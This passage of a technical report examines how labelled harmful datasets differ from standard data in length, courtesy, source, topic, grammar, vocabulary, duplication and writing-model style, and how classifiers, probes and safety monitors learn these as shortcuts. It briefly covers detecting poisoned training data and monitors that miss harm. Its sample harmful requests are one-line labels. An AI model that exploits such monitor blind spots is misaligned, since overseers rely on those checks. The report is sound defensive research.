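# Auditing Labelled Harmful Data for Confounds: How Style, Length and Source Let Models Learn Shortcuts

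## Harmful subsets, standard data and the warmup evaluation

Auditing labelled harmful data for confounds means checking whether the harmful texts in a dataset differ from the ordinary texts beside them in ways that have nothing to do with harm. This matters because much safety work on language models involves training a model to treat the two kinds of text differently, or testing whether it does. The labelled harmful subset consists of training examples marked as harmful. The labels may come from human readers, a classifier, or the way the text was produced, as when a researcher asks a model to write a threatening letter. The standard data consists of the ordinary chats, articles and web pages that developers mix with the harmful subset or contrast with it.

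A tiny invented dataset is enough to see what can go wrong.

| Request | Words | Courtesy word | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a doctor's note. | 4 | no | harmful |
| Help me stalk my ex. | 5 | no | harmful |
| Invent a fake charity to collect donations. | 7 | no | harmful |
| Write a phishing email to a bank's customers. | 8 | no | harmful |
| Please translate this poem, thank you. | 6 | yes | standard |
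| Good morning, would you mind explaining how a heat pump works to someone with no physics? | 16 | yes | standard |
| Hello! Could you please help me plan a vegetarian menu for my sister's birthday dinner next Saturday? | 17 | yes | standard |
| I would be very grateful if you could check the grammar in the covering letter I have pasted below. | 19 | yes | standard |

A human reader separates the two groups by the content of the requests, but a program can separate them without understanding that content. Checking for "please", "would" or "could" classifies all eight requests correctly, and labelling every request of eight words or fewer as harmful classifies seven correctly.

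Length and courtesy are surface features, properties of a text that can change while its harmfulness stays the same. Format and source (the website or dataset a text came from) are others. In this dataset, length and courtesy are also confounds, because they are distributed differently in the harmful subset and the standard data. A model that relies on one of them has learned a shortcut, a rule that uses a confound in place of harm and fails when the confound is no longer correlated with harm. The general idea is older than language-model safety. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a medical imaging paper, credits Geirhos and colleagues with formalising it as the tendency of deep networks to rely on rules that work on benchmark data but fail under changed conditions.

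A feature can be a confound only if it can change without changing the correct label. "Hello! I would be very grateful if you could forge a doctor's note for me" is long and polite but still a request for forgery, and "Plan a vegetarian menu" is short and blunt but still harmless, so neither length nor politeness should decide the label. Let *h*(*x*) be the true label of a text *x* and *s*(*x*) some feature of it. The feature is a surface feature if an edit can turn *x* into *x′* with *s*(*x′*) ≠ *s*(*x*) and *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*). It is a confound in a particular dataset if, in addition, P(*s* | harmful subset) ≠ P(*s* | standard data), so the same feature can be a confound in one dataset and not in another.

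The test is less clean on real text, because an edit to length can also change the harm. Shortening a two-page recipe for a poison to one line, for example, removes some of the harm. A cleaner tool is the matched pair, a harmful and a harmless text that differ only in what makes one harmful, such as "Forge a doctor's note" and "Request a doctor's note".

Researchers usually report how well a classifier separates two sets as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly drawn harmful example higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The table above contains sixteen pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. Scoring requests by shortness ranks fourteen of these pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.875, and the other two pairs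 both involve the six-word translation request. Scoring by the absence of a courtesy word gives 1.0. Both rules are blind baselines, which are classifiers that use only surface features. They show how well one can predict the labels without reading for harm. If a detector reaches 0.95 on a dataset where word count alone reaches 0.94, its score is very weak evidence that it detects harm.

Many of these detectors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to separate toxic from non-toxic online comments. They used the last-layer activations for 8,000 comments, half of them toxic, and measured the probe's AUROC on 2,000 more. Probes need little extra computation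 when a model is already processing the text. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both deploy cascades in which a probe screens for harmful use before any more compute-intensive check. But activations also encode a text's length and style, and a probe can pick those up as readily as harm.

### An older case: COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed how these groups had assembled their data. The positive images came from one source and the negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources lined up perfectly with the diagnosis. (The paper's journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.)

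They rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its positives were 408 images from a public collection gathered from scientific papers' figures and the web. Its negatives came from an archive of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. A standard image network trained on the mixture did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, a source that had contributed nothing to the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this second kind of test a leave-one-source-out test when they repeat it for each source in turn.

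Maps of the regions that most influenced the network's output sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the laterality marker, the small letter that shows which side of the patient is which. The style of this marker differed between the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by almost 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Swapping the markers applies the working test from above to a picture, because it changes the lettering but not the disease.

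The paper addresses the two most obvious alternative explanations for the drop. One is that the network was too complex and had overfitted, but simpler models generalised no better. The other is that it had learned genuine signs of disease that were rarer in Valencia, where a positive label meant a positive laboratory test and the lungs might look normal. The gap remained when images were counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

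Two further results cast doubt on the usual remedies, cleaner data and external testing. The Valencia dataset was supposed to be cleaner because its positives and negatives came from one region and one research team, but networks trained on it also did well on internal tests and badly on external ones. Patient positioning also differed between positives and negatives in both datasets, so shortcuts may explain some of the performance that remained on the external test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later paper on such collections, found that image contrast and sharpness could serve as shortcuts too. According to a 2021 news item from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had widely used the models.

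An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well an X-ray's source alone predicts pneumonia. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two and 0.815 on images from a third. A rule that ranked each image only by how common pneumonia was in its hospital system scored 0.861 on the same two-hospital test. The rule therefore achieved more than four fifths of the network's improvement over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) without using the content of the images.

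### Where safety research uses such pairs

Several lines of work combine harmful prompts from one benchmark with chat logs from somewhere else, which is the text equivalent of taking data from two hospitals.

The most familiar use of labelled harmful data is training harm detectors, which are classifiers that flag dangerous requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes one such training set of 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

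Pretraining filters remove harmful documents before a model trains on them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone build a weapon. A keyword list flags suspect documents. In the milder version of the filter, a classifier trained on labelled examples then decides which of those to remove, so a reminder to cover your cough can stay in the data even though it contains the word "pathogens".

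Other methods keep the harmful text in training. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) inserts a special tag into harmful passages, and when the finished model writes, a search procedure steers away from continuations that make the tag likely. Wang and colleagues leave the text unmarked and change the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Their model reads toxic passages as context, but the loss leaves out its predictions of the toxic words. All the toxic material came from Reddit, so its source was a possible confound, and they controlled for this with a further run that added only non-toxic Reddit sentences. That run did not improve the model's ability to recognise toxicity, so exposure to Reddit's style alone does not explain the improvement in the runs with toxic text.

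Finally, some methods look for harmful examples that have slipped into a training set. *SAGE* (2026) searches for poisoned examples, which an attacker has planted, by comparing the data with a small verified set of clean and poisoned items. To test a similar method, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) hid 97 unsafe exchanges from one dataset among 41,573 ordinary ones from another. It also included 127 exchanges from the unsafe dataset with equally bad prompts but safe replies. This was a sensible precaution, because a method that only recognised the source would flag those as well.

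### The warmup evaluation

A warmup evaluation is a first test of a safety method in which the harmful examples are labelled. The researcher mixes a labelled harmful subset into standard data, applies the method using the labels, and measures the resulting model. In real training data, nobody has labelled all the harm. A method that can handle this is hard to develop from scratch, so it makes sense to start with the easier, labelled version of the problem. Harder tests follow, in which some or all of the harm is unlabelled.

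"Warmup evaluation" is a descriptive phrase in this report, and the literature has no settled term for it. It differs from warmup in training, which is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises to its full value. For example, *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) uses "a warmup ratio of 0.03", meaning that the learning rate rises over the first 3% of training.

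Passing takes two things at once. The harmful behaviour or knowledge has to be low, and ordinary performance has to survive. Either half is trivial alone: a model that produces only gibberish is harmless, and a model that nobody has touched performs as well as ever. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study of filtering at Anthropic, wrote the criterion down explicitly. For a multiple-choice test they compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, after subtracting what guessing would earn:

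score = (accuracy with filtering − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy without filtering − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing. A good filter should score well below 1 on harmful knowledge and close to 1 on everything else. Their chosen filter cut accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the score is 5.8/8.7, or about 0.67. Accuracy on the harmless tests did not drop significantly. The absolute fall was under three points, from a level not far above chance, and the relative figure sounds much better, so it helps to look at both. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a stronger effect. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and its largest models fell to around chance on two medical exams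 with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, come closest to running a warmup evaluation followed by harder ones. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. Their method confines what a model learns from labelled Spanish text to a few designated parameters, then sets those parameters to zero after training. They first labelled every Spanish story, then repeated the experiment with a growing share of the Spanish left unlabelled and mixed in with the English.

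With perfect labels, plain filtering is hard to beat at removing Spanish, since the filtered model never sees any. Once even a few Spanish stories slip through, the filtered model quickly starts to learn the language. The confinement method loses effectiveness more slowly as labelling errors increase, and it removed more Spanish than filtering at every non-zero error rate tested, though it made the model's English somewhat worse. A researcher who tested only with perfect labels would have had little reason to prefer it. Confounds don't affect this result, because Spanish is itself the target of removal. If the aim were to remove harm, and all the harmful stories happened to be in Spanish, harm and language would be about as badly confounded as they could be.

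Passing the warmup evaluation justifies, at a minimum, continuing with the method. A method that cannot handle harm with labels is unlikely to manage without them, and finding this out early takes little effort. But if the harmful examples were all short and blunt, a pass does not show that the method acted on harm, because a method that acted on shortness would also have passed. The pass then does not support the stronger conclusion people usually want to draw, that the method has a fair chance against harm nobody labelled.

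Early tests on labelled data can mislead for other reasons too. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. On these documents, a large model given written instructions had the highest F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), at 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a small fine-tuned model. But in the actual filtering run, using the large model to check the small one's decisions slightly increased the harmful knowledge of the model trained on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the large model had relied on a shortcut.

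## How harmful and standard sets come to differ

Harmful and ordinary examples can differ in length or bluntness because researchers collect the two classes in different ways, usually from whatever is already available. These differences are rarely deliberate. Confounds can come from the texts' source, length, grammatical form, alarming vocabulary, topic, near-duplication, or the language model that wrote them. These factors overlap a lot, and a change of source usually changes several of the others.

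### Source and topic

The two classes often come from separate collections, as in the chest X-ray studies. For example, *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trains a fast filter for harmful prompts on 13,000 harmful examples from an Anthropic red-teaming collection (prompts that people wrote to provoke bad answers) and 13,000 benign ones from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

The test set takes its 2,568 harmful prompts from three other collections, so the harmful half is a reasonable check on new sources. All 2,000 benign prompts come from a held-out part of AlpacaEval, so they don't test how a filter handles benign prompts from new sources. A filter that had learned to flag everything except AlpacaEval prompts would do very well on this test. One of the three harmful collections is in Bengali, so a filter could flag those prompts by language alone.

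Sources are very easy to recognise. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attack and ordinary prompts, many of them entirely malicious or entirely benign, and trained a classifier to identify each prompt's dataset from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time with raw activations and 96.6% with sparse features, which a second network extracts from the activations to make them easier to interpret. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Yet prompts from the same dataset were not strikingly alike, with an average text similarity of 0.635, against 0.545 for prompts from different datasets.

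Topic often correlates with source because the people who build a safety benchmark have particular harms in mind. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts of five safety benchmarks by meaning into six clusters. The GretelAI benchmark concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix on self-harm. The clusters were only moderately distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, and GPT-4 named the topics from just four prompts per cluster. The result therefore supports the claim that benchmarks differ in emphasis, but it is weak evidence for the exact share of each topic.

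If most of the harmful subset is about personal data and almost none of the standard data is, a model can learn to treat the topic itself as a sign of harm. It would then classify a question about how long a clinic should keep patients' addresses as harmful.

### Length

Bennion and colleagues also measured prompt length in five safety benchmarks. The median prompt was between 55 and 136 characters long in Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate, and over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix. These figures do not compare harmful with standard data, but a harmful subset taken from one of these benchmarks will have that benchmark's typical length. If the standard prompts had a median of, say, 300 characters, the BeaverTails prompts would be shorter and the GretelAI prompts longer, so two research groups could end up with length confounds that point in opposite directions.

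Answers also differ in length. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has reasoning models write their own safety training data. In both model series it covers, answers to benign prompts were consistently longer than those to harmful ones because they contained more detailed reasoning. Safe answers to harmful prompts are often refusals, so a short answer may be a sign of refusal more than of harm.

Sometimes the length difference is real but weak. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tries to estimate, from the changes in a model's parameters, how much of its fine-tuning data showed an assistant complying with harmful requests. Length was an obvious rival explanation, so the paper also tested the average length of the training answers as a predictor on its own. Average length separated runs with no harmful data from runs with 5% harmful data at an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70, depending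 on the model. The paper's own measure scored 0.98 or more on the same comparison, which length clearly cannot account for. Length alone still performed well above chance, even with so few harmful examples.

### Questions and commands

Language models now write much of the training data for safety classifiers, and the harmful prompts they write tend to differ in grammar from the harmless ones. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that synthetic safe prompts are typically questions, while harmful ones are typically commands. One safe prompt in the training data of WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, is "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" A harmful one tells the model to write a blog post shaming a teenager.

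To put a number on this, they scored every word *w* in the training data by its local mutual information with a label *y*:

LMI(*w*, *y*) = p(*w*, *y*) · log( p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*) )

The score is high for words that are common and also make the label more likely. The five strongest markers of the safe label in WildGuard's data were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". The markers of harm included "Write", "Generate" and "Create", but also "of", "and" and "the", plausibly because a command to write something has to describe it, and descriptions use many small connecting words. Some markers reflect topic, such as "game", which was a marker of safety. WildGuard's safe prompts include questions about beating difficult levels and mastering fighting moves, probably because video games make it easy to write a harmless prompt that sounds violent.

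Tasawong and colleagues then took the top 100 words for each label and computed the share of each prompt that those words made up. They repeated the calculation on other datasets, using the same two lists.

| Dataset | Safe-label words in safe prompts | Safe-label words in harmful prompts | Harm-label words in safe prompts | Harm-label words in harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (training) | 33.0% | 9.6% | 16.5% | 34.4% |
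| OpenAI moderation set | 7.3% | 7.4% | 26.3% | 24.7% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 8.5% | 23.8% | 30.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 2.5% | 31.2% | 34.3% |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 13.5% |

The large contrast in the first row almost disappears in the others. In the OpenAI moderation set and ToxicChat, which contain prompts from real users, harmful and harmless prompts use the safe-label words about equally often. JailbreakBench consists of hand-written commands in both classes. In XSTest, which is also hand-written, the harmful prompts contain slightly more of the question words than the safe ones. Some shrinkage is expected because the word lists came from WildGuard's data. But if harmful requests were naturally commands and harmless ones naturally questions, the contrast should be much clearer in the real users' prompts than it is.

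The problem also varies between training sets. When the word lists came from the training data of NemoGuard, a different classifier, the safe-label words made up 28.8% of safe prompts and 24.8% of harmful ones, a far smaller gap than WildGuard's.

### Alarming vocabulary

Much safety research reuses two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the 40 most frequent single words, word pairs and three-word phrases across both collections. Phrases such as "without getting caught", "commit identity theft" and "step-by-step instructions" were unusually prominent. Some of these cues are alarming in themselves, while others become alarming only in context. For example, "without", "getting" and "caught" are ordinary words, but together they reveal bad intent when they follow a request for help. Golchin and Wetter also found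 that models respond differently to the requests when the cues are removed.

They conclude that the datasets are unrealistic, since someone with bad intentions would normally hide them. That seems right for competent attackers, but probably less so for the many people who just type what they want. The word counts cannot settle the question because they include no sample of real attacks for comparison. Whether the phrases are a confound depends less on realism than on whether they are much rarer in the standard data, and few people asking for recipes or homework help mention identity theft.

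Harmful and standard sets also differ across their whole vocabulary. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) paired seven collections of malicious prompts with four collections of ordinary instructions and questions. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on each pair, a simple method that adds up evidence from counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was above 0.95 for most pairs. These figures don't measure confounding alone, because a word like "bomb" is part of a request's topic as well as its surface. Still, such a classifier can tell a request to build a bomb from a request to defuse one only by the other words that happen to appear.

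Hate-speech research ran into this problem earlier. Many of its corpora over-represent certain target groups and keywords, so a model can learn to treat a mention of the group as a sign of hatred. *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* (Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues) looked for such patterns in the Call Me Sexist But corpus, whose training portion has 9,541 texts, 1,269 of them sexist. To counter these shortcuts, the corpus already included texts minimally edited to change the correct label, for example by replacing one gendered group with another.

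They fitted a probabilistic grammar to the texts and searched for phrase patterns associated with the sexist label. The strongest pattern covered noun phrases such as "a girl", "a lady" and "a wife". Another covered assertions such as "women should" and "girls should". The countermeasure had therefore not removed the patterns, though each one was weak. The strongest had a mutual information of 0.0045 with the label, roughly 1% of the total uncertainty about whether a text in this corpus is sexist.

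### Near-duplicates

If a few people write hundreds of harmful requests, or a model writes them from one instruction, many will be nearly the same. Golchin and Wetter checked this by computing the similarity of every pair of requests within each dataset. They counted a request as unique if its similarity to every other request was below a threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99. For comparison, they used an equally sized subset of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is a lenient standard, since GSM8K was not designed to cover a wide range of situations.

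Only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique at a similarity threshold of 0.85, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. More than 45% of its requests still had a near-copy at 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99, which is close to word for word. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85, though this was still more than the 3.5% in its GSM8K sample. Part of the gap at the lower thresholds may come from AdvBench's requests being short and alike in form, which tends to raise similarity scores, but this cannot explain much of the result at 0.99.

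Duplication makes other confounds worse, although it is a property of a collection and so does not directly fit the definition of a surface feature. When one template supplies thirty harmful requests, its accidental features (an odd verb, a fixed ending) appear thirty times on one side of the dataset and perhaps never on the other. Duplication also weakens the usual check on held-out data, because a model can pass largely by remembering near-copies from training. If a random fifth of the examples goes into the test set, a test request with one near-copy elsewhere in the data has about an 80% chance of having that copy in the training set. With two near-copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is about 96%.

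### The signature of the writing model

The harmful and standard texts often come from different language models. For instance, a researcher may need an unrestricted model to write the harmful examples but take the standard ones from a commercial chatbot's logs. Models have recognisable writing habits, and these can be enough to predict the labels.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how recognisable different models' answers are. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. The classifier named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then made several altered versions of the answers and trained a new classifier on each.

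| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

The signature therefore survives paraphrase and translation nearly intact. Part of it is word choice, since shuffling the words lowers accuracy only slightly. Part is formatting, such as how often a model uses bold text and headings. Part must also be content, since classifiers still score far above chance on summaries. Each classifier was trained and tested on text altered in the same way, so these results show that the information is still in the text, not that a classifier trained on the originals would recognise the paraphrases.

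Telling the models to be brief or avoid formatting did not help much either. In a separate test with four small open models, where guessing would give 25%, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% with a 100-word limit and to 91.4% with plain text only.

The risk of a confound depends partly on which models write the two sets. Sun and colleagues could barely tell apart answers that one model had produced with different sampling settings (accuracy was between 50% and 60% for each pair of settings). Four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, were harder to distinguish than models from different families, with an accuracy of 59.8% where chance was 25%. But the raw version of a Qwen model was easy to distinguish from the version trained to follow instructions, with an accuracy of 96.8%. This is a problem for safety datasets, because a raw model that has not learned to refuse is an obvious tool for writing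 harmful text. Fine-tuning can also pass on a model's signature. When Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

The same concern applies when people wrote one class and a model wrote or polished the other. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had language models rewrite human-written texts, then ran classifiers that predict an author's traits. When GPT-3.5 had rewritten the texts, the classifiers more often predicted that the author was older and had stronger moral concerns. The shift in age was large, about 1.1 standard deviations. Using a model to tidy the grammar of only the harmful examples could therefore change who seems to have written them. All of these measurements used models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

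### How weak differences add up

Several of the differences above are small enough that a researcher might reasonably ignore any one of them, but ignoring them all is less reasonable because a classifier can combine them. Suppose a surface feature is normally distributed with the same spread in each class, and the two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a classifier adds up *k* independent features like this, the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, grows by a factor of √*k*, and the combined AUROC is Φ(*d*√*k*/√2). The table shows the combined AUROC for three feature strengths.

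| Number of independent features | Each has AUROC 0.60 | Each has AUROC 0.65 | Each has AUROC 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace* found a length difference between its training runs with an AUROC of about 0.65, which would seem small on its own. Seven unrelated differences of that size would together give 0.85, and sixteen would give 0.94, which many papers would report as a working harm detector.

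Real features are rarely independent. Commands are often shorter than polite questions, so a classifier that already uses grammatical form gains less from length. The table therefore overstates how well any particular set of seven features would separate the classes. But a text has far more than seven features. Sun and colleagues reached 85.5% on the five chat models with a simple linear classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, including ordinary ones such as "overall" and "based on". Fomin's datasets, which differed only modestly in average similarity, are another example. A model may therefore be able to separate the classes even when each confound, checked separately, seems too weak to matter.

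### Differences that real harmful text also has

Some of these differences are by-products of collection. If someone gathered harmful and harmless prompts from the same users in the same way, the features typical of AlpacaEval, the thirty copies of one template and the recognisable traits of a particular writing model would no longer indicate one class. The contrast between questions and commands also seems to be a by-product, at least in the form it takes in WildGuard's training data, since it nearly vanishes among real users. Such differences are fairly easy to judge because they have no connection with harm, and a detector loses nothing of value by ignoring them.

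Alarming vocabulary also correlates with harm outside the dataset. People who want to build a bomb do sometimes write "bomb", and sexist posts contain many sentences that begin with "women should". Such wording is still a surface feature, since "women should have equal pay" has the same opening as a sexist remark. Topic also correlates with harm, because some subjects attract more dangerous requests than others. Length does too in some cases, because an attacker who wraps a request in an elaborate fictional scene needs more words.

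This kind of difference is harder to judge partly because a classifier that ignores it may catch fewer harmful prompts. Tasawong and colleagues tried to reduce WildGuard's reliance on the words that mark harm. They shuffled the words of each test prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted a portion of the classifier's score for the shuffled version from its score for the original. At full strength, the correction raised precision (the share of flagged prompts that were actually harmful) from 69.2% to 75.0%. It also lowered recall (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier caught) from 93.6% to 86.3%, evidently because some of the classifier's correct decisions had depended on the same words as its mistakes.

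Fomin found something similar inside a model. He removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. Average accuracy at detecting attacks in unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, with one gaining 21.4 points and another losing 34.4. Average accuracy should have risen or stayed the same if the removed directions had carried only irrelevant information about the source. Fomin takes this as a sign that the information about source and safety partly overlaps, but he does not call it proof.

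It is also hard to measure how strong the correlation is in real harmful text. Logs from real users help, but each comes from one service over one period, and someone still has to label them. Annotators and classifiers find openly worded harm much more easily than disguised harm. Any disguised requests they miss end up in the standard data, which makes alarming words look like a better guide to harm than they are. A dataset can therefore exaggerate a real difference even if it contains no artificial examples.

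## How training turns a confound into a shortcut

A confound becomes a shortcut when training gives it more weight than the signs of actual harm. This can happen because the confound predicts the labels better than those signs do, or because it is easier to learn.

### When the confound is the better predictor

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of harmful and standard texts. A surface feature, here a blunt style, is present in 95% of the harmful texts and 5% of the standard ones. A harm cue, meaning some imperfect sign of harmful content, is right 85% of the time, so it is present in 85% of the harmful texts and 15% of the standard ones. Within each class the two features are independent. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a text is harmful are then a sum with one term per feature:

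log odds of harm = ± ln(0.95/0.05) ± ln(0.85/0.15) = ± 2.94 ± 1.73

Each term is positive if its feature is present and negative if it is absent, which gives four cases.

| Style | Harm cue | Share of texts | Log odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Present | 40.75% | +4.68 | 99.1% |
| Blunt | Absent | 9.25% | +1.21 | 77.0% |
| Polite | Present | 9.25% | −1.21 | 23.0% |
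| Polite | Absent | 40.75% | −4.68 | 0.9% |

A classifier that labels a text harmful when the log odds are positive will follow the style whenever the two cues disagree, because style shifts the log odds by 2.94 and the harm cue shifts them by only 1.73. It therefore gives the same labels as it would if it ignored the harm cue. The next table compares it with a classifier that uses only the harm cue.

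| Test data | Accuracy using both features | Accuracy using the harm cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as the training set | 95% | 85% |
| Style unrelated to harm | 50% | 85% |
| Harmful texts in standard style | 0% | 85% |

The training algorithm worked correctly. No rule based on these two features is more accurate than the shortcut on data like the training set, and more of the same data would lead to the same weights. A developer who chooses between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy will choose the shortcut, because it scores ten points higher.

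The harm cue still affects the scores. Among polite texts, those with the cue score −1.21 and those without it score −4.68, so the classifier ranks polite harmful texts above polite harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.85, even though it flags no polite texts. If style is unrelated to harm and both styles are equally common, the AUROC is 0.675 and the accuracy is 50%. The same shortcut can therefore look very different depending on which measure a paper reports.

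Real texts usually contain more than one sign of harm. If the classifier had two independent cues that were each right 85% of the time, they would together contribute 3.47 when they agreed, enough to outweigh the style. The classifier would then catch 72% of harmful texts in standard style, still less than the 85% it would catch using one cue and ignoring style. How much a model relies on a confound therefore depends on how much other evidence it has learned to use.

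### When the confound is only easier to learn

Neural networks can also learn a shortcut when a better rule is available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. They counted a feature as simpler if its decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces. A single cut at zero separated the two classes on the simple feature, while on the complex features the classes alternated in five or seven bands.

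To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once did not affect accuracy, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. Networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was removed from the data.

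The preference persisted when the simple feature was a worse predictor. In one dataset, a network using only the simple feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the complex features could reach 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, and trying different learning rates and other training settings did not change this. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, in which the weight on the simple feature becomes far larger than the weight on an equally predictive complex one.

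These cases are extreme by design. Outside such datasets it is hard to say what counts as one feature, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data for this reason. Shah and colleagues also only hypothesize that spurious features in real data are simple, but this seems plausible for safety data. A model can detect courtesy from single words, but it has to combine a verb with its object to tell forging a doctor's note from requesting one.

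### How one feature slows the learning of another

Networks learn from their remaining errors, and a feature that is easy to learn removes those errors early. A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a surface feature and a harm cue both match the label perfectly, but the surface feature is three times as large in the model's activations, which makes it easier to use. Let *y* be +1 for harmful texts and −1 for standard ones. The model's output is

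*f* = *w*₁ · 3*y* + *w*₂ · *y*

with both weights starting at zero. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e^(−*yf*)). With this loss, each step of gradient descent (the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss) changes *w*₁ in proportion to 3*e* and *w*₂ in proportion to *e*, where *e* is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong label.

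The weight on the surface feature is therefore always three times the weight on the harm cue. The feature is also three times as large as the cue, so it supplies nine tenths of the output. When the model reaches 99% confidence, *yf* is 4.60, of which 4.14 comes from the surface feature and 0.46 from the harm cue. By then *e* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the model learns very slowly from then on, and further training would not change the ratio. If the model is given a harmful text in standard style, the two contributions conflict, and it is 97.5% confident in the wrong answer. If it had trained on the harm cue alone to the same confidence, the cue would have supplied the whole 4.60.

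Researchers call this gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case where features that occur often within a class slow the learning of rarer ones. This is another reason to worry about near-duplicates, since a phrase that appears in thirty copies of one template could slow the learning of a sign of harm that appears in only two or three requests.

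*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a general definition. Let *s*₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data and *z*₂* the fully trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

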